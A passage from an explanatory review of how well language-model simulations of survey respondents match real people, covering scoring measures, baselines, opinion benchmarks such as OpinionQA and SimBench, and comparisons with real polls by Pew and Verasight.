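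In this example, a model reaches a seemingly respectable accuracy of 0.74 without any information that distinguishes one respondent from another. Answering "3" for everyone scores slightly higher. Even the best possible pairing of the model's answers with respondents reaches only 0.86, because the model's answers vary too little to match everyone's.

The correlation in the last column is Pearson's. With x for the human answers, y for the model's, and bars for their averages,

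r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether people with higher answers also get higher predictions. It is not affected by errors in the average or spread of the predictions, so a model that predicts two points too high for everyone, or halves all the differences between people, can still have a correlation of 1. If the model predicts the same answer for everyone, the formula divides by zero, and some researchers then count the correlation as 0.

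The Brier score suits models that state a probability for each option instead of choosing one. If fₖ is the stated probability and oₖ is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others, the score for one answer is

Brier = Σₖ (fₖ − oₖ)²

and lower is better. Complete certainty about the right option scores 0, and complete certainty about a wrong one scores 2. If the model in the example gave each person its overall distribution as the forecast, it would average 0.91, which is worse than the 0.80 of an even split. Certainty about "3" for everyone would average 1.40, though it gets more answers exactly right than either. The score punishes overconfidence, which exact agreement can't detect. But a low score doesn't prove that the model can tell people apart. The true human distribution, repeated for everybody, scores 0.78. Researchers therefore often report a skill score, 1 minus the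 model's Brier score divided by the score of that reference forecast. The example's skill score is −0.17.

### Floors

An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the score of a trivial method. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built digital twins of Americans from their answers to over 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies. Random answers had an accuracy of 0.629, a model given no information about the person had 0.734, and one given only demographics had 0.746. The full twins had 0.748, only 0.002 higher than the model given demographics.

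The score for random answers shows how well a model could do by guessing. The modal baseline gives everyone the most common human answer, so a model needs some knowledge of who answers differently to beat it. For scales, this baseline can use the average answer instead. Testing the model without telling it anything about the person shows how much of its score comes from general knowledge of people and how much the persona adds.

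The modal baseline has an advantage over the simulations because finding the most common answer requires looking at the human answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, checked how much this matters. They simulated the answers of 1,052 Americans to 150 General Social Survey questions. Predicting the most common answer in their own sample was right 59.3% of the time. For the 132 questions that also appeared in the public 2022 survey, predicting the most common answer in that survey was right 56.3% of the time, still far above the 35% for random guessing.

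A conventional statistical model is a tougher comparison. It can be a regression on age, education and party, which is the natural comparison for a demographic persona, or a model that uses everything known about the person. Park and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard prediction method, on demographics and answers to other survey questions, and got 72.6% of answers right. Their best simulation, whose persona contained an interview and survey answers, got 72.8%. The trees had also learned from other participants' answers to the question being predicted, which the language model never saw. With 25 participants' answers per question the trees got 57.6% right, and with 100 they got 66.9%. The statistical model can't be used without human answers to the question, but if a researcher already has hundreds, it may do just as well as the language model and is cheaper.

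### Ceilings and normalised accuracy

People don't always agree with themselves. When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions two weeks later, 79.5% of the answers were the same. It would be unreasonable to expect a simulation to get 100%, so researchers often divide its accuracy by this test-retest agreement:

normalised accuracy = accuracy / test-retest agreement

For the best simulation, dividing by the test-retest agreement gives 72.8 / 79.5, or 92%. This adjustment is reasonable, but it moves every score closer to 100% and doesn't account for the modal baseline. The last column of the table instead shows how much of the distance from the modal baseline to the test-retest agreement each method covers.

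| | Answers correct | Divided by test-retest agreement | Share of the gap above the modal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | below 0 |
| Modal baseline | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview and survey persona | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A headline could therefore accurately report 73%, 92% or 67% for the same simulation. The score for the demographic persona varies far more, from an apparently decent 76% to a nearly worthless 5%.

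Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, re-examined a set of digital twins. In their reconstruction of the original evaluation, the twins reached 89.0% of test-retest accuracy. A baseline that predicted the average answer of the other participants, using no information about the person, reached 92.6%. This baseline beat the language model in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on accuracy scales from 0 to 100. Of the 52 empirical papers in their review that applied simulated answers, only six compared them with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported this baseline.

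Test-retest agreement isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy, either. If someone says yes to a question 80% of the time and no otherwise, two of their answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. A person's earlier answer contains random error that a good prediction can avoid. A normalised accuracy of 100% therefore means that the model predicts a person's answer as well as their earlier answer does, though a better prediction may be possible.

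### Two directions of correlation

"Correlation with human answers" can mean two different things. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) calls them participant-profile correlation, computed across the questions one person answers, and item-level correlation, computed across the people who answer one question. In this invented example, four people rate the seriousness of three local problems from 0 to 10. Each cell gives the person's answer, then the model's.

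| | Litter | Traffic | Rents | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 / 3 | 6 / 4 | 9 / 7 | 0.96 |
| Ben | 3 / 1 | 4 / 6 | 7 / 7 | 0.80 |
| Carla | 1 / 3 | 6 / 6 | 7 / 9 | 0.93 |
| Dev | 1 / 1 | 4 / 4 | 9 / 9 | 1.00 |
| Correlation across people | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Across questions, the correlation averages 0.92. A model can score this high just by reflecting that people generally worry more about rents than about litter. Across people, the correlation is zero for every question, so the model's answers don't show which of the four worries most about rents. Its answers are the four people's own sets of answers, with three assigned to the wrong person. Giving everybody the average ratings (2, 5 and 8) would raise the correlation across questions to 0.97.

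Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in the data from Peng and colleagues' studies. The correlation across questions averaged 0.35 for the language model and 0.42 for the average answers of other participants. Peng and colleagues found a correlation across people of only 0.20. They point out that social scientists more often need the correlation across people, because social scientists want to know who is likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product. The correlation across questions can still show which of several problems a group takes most seriously, but it shouldn't count as evidence that a model predicts how individuals differ.

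One way to remove what everybody has in common is to subtract each question's average human answer from both the human and the simulated answers, then correlate what is left. Ahn and colleagues square this correlation and call it de-meaned R². This measure has its own ceiling, because people's departures from the average are partly random. In a dataset where participants answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the variance in those departures was stable. No model could therefore be expected to score above 61%, and the digital twins scored 5%.

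A simpler check is to shuffle the simulated answers among participants. This leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so any score that remains doesn't depend on information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues shuffled the answers of the twins from Peng and colleagues' studies 10,000 times, and de-meaned R² fell from 4.4% to less than 0.04% every time. The twins therefore contained some information about particular people, though not much.

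### When correlation rises and accuracy doesn't

Even across people, a model's predictions can have a high correlation with the answers but low accuracy, or the reverse. In this example, four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and two models predict their answers.

| | Answers | Mean | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | – | – |
| Model A | 3, 4, 4, 3 | 3.5 | 0.83 | 0 |
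| Model B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 0.83 | 1 |

Both models are off by an average of one point per person, so their accuracy is the same. Model B rates all four people too high but puts them in the right order, so a company deciding whom to send an offer would want model B. A pollster estimating average support would want model A, which gets the average exactly right but the order wrong.

Correlation with human answers can improve with little or no change in accuracy. When Peng and colleagues replaced demographic personas with full ones, the correlation for people's ratings of how little control they felt they had rose from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, found that letting models reason before answering improved the rank-order correlation with German survey respondents without changing accuracy.

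Splitting the error into parts can show where such a gap comes from. For personality tests, Park and colleagues split each simulated person's error into the overall level of the scores, their spread, and the pattern of high and low traits. Personas made from interviews and personas made from survey answers reproduced the pattern equally well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.82. But the interview personas' scores were further off in level and too spread out, so their average error was 0.57 points on a five-point scale, versus 0.49 for the survey personas.

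## Which benchmarks are used, and what do they contain?

Results are hard to compare when every study picks its own questions, prompts and measures. Public benchmarks keep at least the questions and human answers the same, so anyone can test a new model on them. Researchers built the first two in 2023, mainly to find out whose opinions chatbots express. Later benchmarks test more directly whether a model can predict how people answer.

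### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a benchmark built from 15 American Trends Panel polls. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics such as guns, privacy and health, with the answer distributions of 60 American demographic groups. Researchers give the model each question with lettered options and record the probability it assigns to each letter. The alignment score is 1 minus the earth mover's distance between the model's and humans' answer distributions, scaled from 0 to 1 and averaged over questions. The score excludes refusals because "refused" has no place in the order of the other options.

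*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to other countries with a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The dataset records only each country's overall answers, so it can't be used to test whether a model captures differences within a country. A model's score for a country is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answers and the country's.

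The 2023 scores are out of date, but they show how easily this kind of score can mislead. OpenAI's small base model ada had an alignment of 0.79 to 0.83 with Americans of different incomes and ideologies, while its much more capable post-trained model, text-davinci-003, scored only 0.66 to 0.72. But a model that split its probability evenly among the options would score about 0.82, judging by the distance calculated on about 500 of the questions in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025). Ada could have got its score by spreading its answers evenly whatever the question, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found base models tend to do. Text-davinci-003 had the opposite problem, typically putting more than 99% of its probability on one option.

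The original procedure requires token probabilities, so researchers can't repeat it on current models that withhold them. Studies also use the name "OpinionQA" for different sets of questions. Suh and colleagues used about 500 questions, while *SimBench* includes 736 under that name.

### Default and steered opinions

Researchers can use these datasets to test whose opinions a model expresses when given no persona, and whether it can take on a particular group's opinions when told to. Santurkar and colleagues call the first property representativeness and the second steerability.

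A model's default answers can't match both Democrats and Republicans on gun control, but a steerable model could match each group when prompted to answer as one of its members. A model with left-leaning defaults might therefore still simulate conservatives well. Its defaults affect what ordinary chatbot users read, but they are only indirect evidence of how it simulates respondents, because it is given a persona for that task.

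By default, the base models were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. All the models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Santurkar and colleagues then prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. They identified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member.

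Steering improved most models' scores modestly, but the gaps between groups remained. Even this improvement is somewhat overstated, because the score for each question uses whichever description brought the model closest to the human answers, and a researcher without those answers couldn't make that choice.

Durmus and colleagues found that a model from Anthropic was by default most similar to people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring it closest to speakers of those languages. Asking how someone from Russia would respond did make its answers most similar to Russians' overall, but not on every question. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it overshot badly:

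| | "Morally unacceptable" |
|---|---|
| Americans | about 31% |
| Russians | about 31% |
| Model, by default | 0.8% |
| Model, asked to answer as a Russian | 73.9% |

About 42% of Russians chose "morally acceptable", to which the steered model gave a probability of 0.5%.

### SubPOP and distributional alignment

SubPOP, which Suh and colleagues released in 2025, is both a training set and a test. Its 3,229 training questions come from Pew polls that OpinionQA doesn't use, and its 133 test questions come from the General Social Survey. A model trained on SubPOP is therefore tested on questions written by a different organisation. The prompt gives one fact about a group, such as that its members live in the South, and the model has to match the distribution of that group's answers. The tests cover 22 American groups.

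The score is the average earth mover's distance, so lower is better. Suh and colleagues also report the distance for an even split and for a random resample of the real respondents. The resample shows how much error comes from sampling alone.

| | OpinionQA | SubPOP test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, told to pretend to be a group member | 0.209 | 0.247 |
| Even split | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, group given as an earlier survey answer | 0.138 | 0.160 |
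| Llama 3 70B, trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Given the same information, the same model did better or worse than an even split depending on how the prompt described the group. With the better prompt, it closed 27% of the gap between an even split and a resample of real people on both tests. Training on survey data improved results much more.

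*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2025) also covers matching the full distribution of answers. The later benchmark SimBench cites it to justify asking post-trained models to state percentages. Suh and colleagues used its answer format to show models five example questions with the distribution of human answers to each. Llama 3 70B made worse predictions with those examples than with the best prompt that left them out.

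### SimBench

SimBench combines 20 datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries. It includes opinion polls, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles, general knowledge questions and ratings of jokes. One part has 7,167 test cases about broad populations, such as American crowd workers. The other has 6,343 test cases from five large surveys, about people who share one trait, such as being 30 to 49 years old.

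The SimBench prompt tells the model that it is "a group of individuals with these shared characteristics". Post-trained models then state what percentage of the group would choose each option. For base models, the researchers instead read the probabilities assigned to the answer labels. SimBench therefore tests how well models predict a group's answers. It doesn't show whether the answers of hundreds of separate personas would produce the same result when combined.

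One of its questions, taken from OpinionQA, asks people to describe their household's finances. The percentages below are invented to show how the scoring works.

| | Live comfortably | Meet basic expenses with a little left over | Just meet basic expenses | Don't have enough for basic expenses | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 33% | 21% | 10% | 1% |
| Model | 25% | 40% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
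| Even split | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

1. The model's total variation distance from the people is half of 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 1 points, or 0.11.
2. The even split's distance is half of 15 + 13 + 1 + 10 + 19 points, or 0.29.
3. The score is 100 × (1 − 0.11 / 0.29), or 62.

If the even split's average distance over the whole dataset, which SimBench uses instead, were 0.33, the model would score 67.

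OpinionQA's method drops the refusals and rescales the human answers to 100%. The cumulative shares then differ by 0.104, 0.037 and 0.001, which add up to 0.141 steps. Dividing by the scale's three steps gives 0.047, and subtracting that from 1 gives an alignment of 0.95. The even split would score 0.85.

Offering "Refused" as an answer option raises a model's SimBench score, which measures how much better the model predicts human answers than an even split across the options. An even split gives 20% to "Refused", which almost nobody chooses, so it is easy to beat. A model that scores 62 with that option would score 44 without it.

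### What SimBench found

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest in SimBench's tests, at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 at 34.6 and DeepSeek-R1 at 34.5. These models date from early 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well today's best models would do.

The models were best at ordinary survey questions and worse at predicting choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports a similar gap, with average scores of 65.9 out of 100 on tests of attitudes and 56.1 on tests of behaviour. On SimBench's questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy theories and jokes, even the best models often did worse than simply predicting that people would split evenly among the possible answers. SimBench suggests that post-training discourages models from expressing such views, though this seems to explain the results for conspiracy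 theories better than those for jokes.

Larger models generally did better. The post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.2 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion, a gain of roughly 16 to 18 points for each tenfold increase in size. However, the 12-billion and 27-billion versions of Google's Gemma 3 scored about the same. Across eight models, scores had a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. This suggests that newer models would score higher, though eight models is a small sample.

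The effect of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. SimBench measures disagreement with normalised entropy, where hₖ is the share of people who choose option k and K is the number of options:

H = −Σₖ hₖ log hₖ / log K

Normalized entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the options are equally popular. Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. At higher entropy, post-training lowered scores.

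In a statistical analysis, the estimated overall benefit of post-training was 4.7 points. Less varied predictions accounted for a loss of 1.7 points, and everything else, probably including better instruction-following, accounted for a gain of 6.5. Some small models lost far more than they gained. For example, OLMo 2 7B fell from 2.6 before post-training to −21.4 after it.

There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. First, SimBench read probabilities from base models but asked post-trained ones for percentages, so the difference isn't due to training alone. Post-trained models did much worse when SimBench read their probabilities too. Second, a model that spreads its answers evenly on every question will score well wherever people are evenly divided. This may partly explain base models' better results on divisive questions.

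Adding a group trait to the prompt lowered scores by an average of 1.2 points for gender, 5.0 for politics and 9.9 for religiosity. SimBench chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

### Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study

Twin-2K-500 can be used to test predictions about individuals. More than 2,000 Americans each answered 500 questions over four waves, which took 145 minutes in total on average. Of the 500 questions, 279 came from personality tests and 85 tested cognitive ability. The rest covered demographics, economic preferences, product prices and classic experiments on biases in judgement. The persona built from one person's answers is about 128,000 characters long.

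In their first test, these twins answered questions left out of the persona with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of test-retest accuracy. But the test used well-known experiments that models might have seen in training, and it didn't compare the twins with demographic personas. Peng and colleagues therefore invited the participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. The main scores for each outcome are accuracy and the correlation across people.

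The answers are public, so other researchers can test new kinds of twins on them. But they can't ask the same people new questions, because Peng and colleagues keep the participants' recruitment IDs private.

### Newer tests and gaps in coverage

Newer models have mostly been tested on other benchmarks. *OdysSim* (2026) covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among others, but its 23 tests don't include SimBench, and many of them are about conversation, role-play or reasoning about what other people believe.

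In November 2026, Ye, Huo and colleagues published scores for individual predictions in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. Their specialised model, Chiron, had an average accuracy of 0.504 across 29 domains, mostly questionnaires, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general models. They assembled the test themselves and trained Chiron on data from other people in 25 of the domains, which gives it an advantage.

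Chen and colleagues' benchmark has only 26 questions, but its World Values Survey respondents come from 63 countries. It mainly adds conventional statistical baselines, which Chen and colleagues note are missing from WorldValuesBench and SocioBench, two other tests of individual answers.

| | Source of human answers | Size | Whose answers the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Pew polls | 1,498 questions | Americans overall and 60 groups |
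| GlobalOpinionQA | Pew and World Values Survey | 2,556 questions | Whole countries |
| SubPOP | Pew and General Social Survey | 3,362 questions | 22 American groups |
| SimBench | 20 datasets | 13,510 test cases | Broad populations and groups with one shared trait |
| Twin-2K-500 and mega-study | Returning participants | 500 questions, then 164 outcomes | Individual Americans |

Three of the five benchmarks cover only the United States. SimBench is much more international, with only 27.9% of its data from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. But its coverage depends on which survey data are openly available. Iceland, for example, appears in 81 test cases and China in 47. SimBench uses English versions of all its questions, so its results for Bolivia don't show how well a model would simulate Bolivians in Spanish.

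OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and SubPOP mostly contain questions about politics and society. In SimBench, about 42% of the test cases on broad populations and all of those on narrower groups come from opinion surveys. Twin-2K-500 focuses more on personality and cognitive ability.

Most of the human answers are also old enough for current models to have seen them in training. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA have been freely available since 2023, and SimBench's African and Latin American surveys are from the same year. Peng and colleagues ran new experiments for the mega-study, but its data are now public too.

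## How closely do simulated samples match real polls?

Pollsters measure error in percentage points, for the whole sample and for each group in it, and benchmark scores are hard to convert into those terms. Since 2025, several organisations have compared simulated samples with real ones more directly by asking people and simulated respondents the same questions. Some of them sell human or simulated surveys, so they have a financial interest in the results.

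### Pew Research Center's digital twins

Pew Research Center built digital twins of members of its own survey panel, which provides unusually good human data, for *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, published September 30, 2026). A language model received each member's demographic profile and earlier answers, then completed new questionnaires as that person (Wang, Shan and Ku, *Necessary for What?*, 2026). Pew compared the twins with the panel overall and by race, age and party.

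This was a fairly generous test. The twins were based on more information than the few demographic facts in a typical silicon sample, and each one represented a real panel member, so the simulated sample had a realistic mix of people. Chapekis and colleagues still concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also found that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

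Pew Research Center isn't neutral either, since it believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. But its findings fit earlier research. According to Pew's summary, that research shows that AI-generated estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar design but found that models made groups look too similar rather than too different. They used 1,000 respondents to a Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 American respondents to the International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in many countries. Each model saw eight of a person's earlier answers, with or without 15 demographic facts. The models preserved group differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes towards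 government and inequality. These errors were largest for religious affiliation and ethnic origin, and they persisted in the larger models.

The answer format may explain part of the disagreement. Pew's twins each filled in a questionnaire, whereas Wang and colleagues recorded the model's probability for every option. Twins that always give the most likely answer exaggerate majorities, so a 20-point gap between groups with 60% and 40% support could grow to 100 points. Using probabilities avoids this problem, but the gap will be too small if the model barely distinguishes the groups. The two studies also used different questions, so the answer format is only one possible explanation.

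### Trump's approval rating

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, had published six reports on simulated samples by November 2026. For the first report, it polled 1,500 American adults in June 2025. It then gave several language models the demographic and political details of these people and had the models answer in their place.

The two main questions were about Donald Trump's approval rating and the party people would vote for in Congress. Depending on the model, the simulated shares were off by 4 to 23 percentage points, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump. It also almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of people did.

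Results were worse for subgroups. The average error was about 8 points, and the error for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump was as high as 15. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, looking back at the first report, reports an average subgroup error of 10 points and errors that could reach 30 for the smallest subgroups.

Some of the error for small groups comes from the human poll. A representative sample of 1,500 Americans includes roughly 180 Black adults, so the margin of sampling error for that group is about 7 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point error. For a group of 30 people, the margin is about 18 points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a 30-point error either, but the sample is too small to measure the error precisely.

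This makes it hard to check simulations of the groups for which they would be most useful. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) test accuracy separately for rare types of respondent, and note that people consider simulating them one of the method's main advantages. Black Republicans are one such group. If one in ten of those 180 Black adults is a Republican, the poll has 18 of them and a margin of error of about 23 points. A persona for this group is also harder for a model to interpret than most, because race and party usually predict different political views and the answers depend on how much weight the model gives each. Pew's larger errors for Republicans and for Black adults don't show how accurate a model is for people who are both. Measuring that requires a much larger human sample, or one that deliberately recruits more people from the group.

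### How errors cancel out

A simulation can be close on the topline and still be well off for most groups, because the topline error is an average of the group errors, weighted by each group's share of the population:

topline error = Σ (group's share of the population × group's error)

Errors in opposite directions therefore offset each other. In this invented example, the percentages show how many people approve of a president.

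| | Group A (60% of people) | Group B (40% of people) | Topline | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 70% | 46% | 40 points |
| Simulation that exaggerates the gap | 20% | 85% | 46% | 65 points |
| Simulation that shrinks the gap | 42% | 52% | 46% | 10 points |

Both simulations get the topline exactly right but are off by 10 to 18 points in every group. A researcher would describe a bitterly divided country using one and a fairly united country using the other. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) points out that a simulated panel can even match a topline while reversing subgroup patterns. Approval of 50% in group A and 40% in group B would also give a topline of 46%.

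The errors cancel only for this mix of the two groups. In a state where group A makes up 40% of the population and group B 60%, true approval is 54%, but the first simulation gives 59% and the second 48%. A simulation that reproduces a national poll may therefore be wrong for a single state or for voters alone.

Wang and colleagues also found that adding a person's demographic profile to the prompt improved the open-weight models' estimates for the whole population. Most of that improvement remained when they replaced the profile with one from census data or with a synthetic persona, neither of which described the respondent. Comparisons between groups improved only when the profile was the respondent's own.

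### The 2026 Senate elections

Election forecasts can be checked against the actual result, and if the election is still to come, no model can have read about the outcome. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested forecasts of 14 competitive races this way. Verasight drew 1,000 personas for each state from a table of 21 million combinations of personal characteristics, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. It then used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight froze these forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with averages of real polls from the same day.

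The main measure is the error in the margin between the two parties. If the Democrat wins by 4 points and the forecast has the Republican ahead by 2, the error is 6 points. The root-mean-square error squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so large errors count for more.

| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
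| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error left after removing the average lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row can be calculated from the first two, because the squared root-mean-square error equals the squared average lean plus the variance of the errors across races. It shows that much of the simulation's disadvantage came from leaning further towards Republicans, and that the simulation was only slightly worse at telling the states apart. Matching the personas to the 2024 results may have contributed to the lean, since 2024 was a better year for Republicans than 2026.

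The polls performed poorly too. According to *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026), pre-election polls generally got the direction of the results right but understated the Democrats' advantage. With only 14 races and preliminary vote counts, calling one more winner correctly means little. An 8.3-point error in the margin corresponds to an error of only about 4 points in each candidate's share, so it isn't directly comparable with Verasight's errors on other questions.

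Verasight also compared the simulated votes of different groups with estimates from the CNN Voter Poll, a large survey of voters. The simulation mostly got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but it understated their size. It erred most for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, none of whom have a firm partisan habit for the model to rely on. In Argyle and colleagues' original study, GPT-3 also did little better than chance for pure independents.

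### Claims by companies that sell simulations

Sellers of simulated samples report much better results. The best-documented claim is about Electric Twin, a British company. In a study of 7,755 people in the UK, researchers compared its simulated audience with respondents from seven online sources, including standard panels, the research platform Prolific, and people recruited through Facebook and Instagram. Everyone got the same questions, on subjects such as household finances, grocery shopping and British military intervention in Ukraine. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* that the simulated results fell within the range of the human samples on most questions.

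The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. But Electric Twin paid for the study, and both authors hold shares in the company and have advisory or founding roles there. Similar caution applies to Verasight's results, because its business benefits when simulated samples fail.

The choice of test is a larger problem than the funding. The human samples differed by as much as 20 points on voting intention. If a party gets 20% in one sample and 40% in another, any simulated figure in between passes. Weighting the samples to match the population reduced the differences between sources by more than 80%, so the test is much stricter with weighted results. Either way, all seven sources rely on people who choose to take part online, so a simulation can match them and still share their errors. The results also show that the realistic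 alternative to a simulation is often a cheap online sample with its own problems, which is a lower standard than Pew's panel.

StatSocial, another seller, advertises that its digital twins came within 0.7 points of both candidates' shares of the 2024 popular vote. The claim appears in *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* (2026), published long after the election. This is much weaker evidence than a forecast, because a language model's training data may include the result.

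### Results outside the United States

The most extensive test outside the United States covers 30 countries. Chuyao Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated 685 European Social Survey respondents per country and asked them 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and well-being. For each question, Wang correlated the countries' average simulated answers with their average human answers.

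When the persona gave only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03, so the model could not predict how countries differ from the age and gender of their samples. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding facts such as education, income and political orientation did not consistently raise it further. Wang concludes that the model applies one general assumption about a country to everybody in it. The model's predictions of individual answers were close to useless in every version of the test.

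A correlation of 0.52 is low given how reliable the human averages were: two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.98. Averaging the human answers from neighbouring countries came closer to each country's actual level of support than any simulation did, and ranked the countries about as well. Wang used only two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and wrote all the prompts in English. Larger models may know more about each country, but they would have to do much better than these two to be worth using where neighbouring countries have survey data.

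On some questions, the model ranked the countries backwards. Suppose people rate their health from 1 ("very good") to 5 ("very bad"), but the prompt says only that the scale runs from 1 to 5. A model that treats higher numbers as better will give the highest numbers to the healthiest countries. Labeling both ends of the scale in words stopped these reversals. A seemingly serious error about national attitudes can come from misreading the scale, and researchers can check for this before attributing the error to gaps in the model's knowledge.

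*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated respondents with the Korea Media Panel Survey and found that the simulated answers failed to reproduce people's use of digital and AI services. One cause was that the answers didn't match the period of the survey. Another was that the differences between age groups followed stereotypes. The use of AI services changes quickly, so a model trained on older text could give outdated answers even if that text covered Korea well.

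### Which questions come out well

In Verasight's experiments, the accuracy of simulated samples differed greatly between questions that pollsters ask constantly and questions that are new or obscure. THESEUS, in the table, is a digital-twin system that Verasight tested in experiments replicating popular industry methods.

| | Difference between simulated and human toplines |
|---|---|
| Party vote for Congress, THESEUS | 1.8 points |
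| Trump approval, THESEUS | 2.1 points |
| Trump approval, best model in Verasight's first test | about 4 points |
| Newer or lower-profile questions, THESEUS | up to 12.8 points |
| New questions about immigration, Verasight's second report | 9.8 to 18.2 points |

The figure for Verasight's first test comes from its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, and the last row comes from a summary in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*.

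Trump's approval rating has several features that make it easy to simulate. News reports publish it constantly, so a model may have read it many times. It also changes fairly slowly, and it depends so strongly on party that a persona's party affiliation is enough to predict most answers. Because these features occur together, Verasight's comparison doesn't show which of them matters most. The Senate test gives some evidence that party matters, since the simulation did worst for people without a firm attachment to one. The Korean results suggest that stability matters too.

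The subject of the questions could also explain some of the difference. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated averages with results from the World Values Survey, whose questions aren't new. The simulated averages were off by about 0.6 standard deviations for immigration attitudes, roughly twice the error for moral attitudes. The simulated answers to Verasight's new questions may therefore have been inaccurate partly because the questions were about immigration.

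*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that a simulated sample failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political questions. In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which it then put to 2,000 American adults and to the simulated sample. Letting outsiders propose the questions made it harder for Verasight to bias the test against the simulation.

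Simulating more respondents doesn't help much. For a question with 50% support, going from 500 respondents to 5,000 reduces the standard error from 2.2 points to 0.7. But when Verasight made this change, the difference from the human results fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Nearly all of the error was a bias that the simulated respondents shared, and averaging over more of them can't remove it. Using newer models, combining several models and giving models live news didn't help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse. The lack of improvement with live news suggests that outdated information isn't the main cause of the bias, at least on American questions.

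## Can a model predict one particular person's answers?

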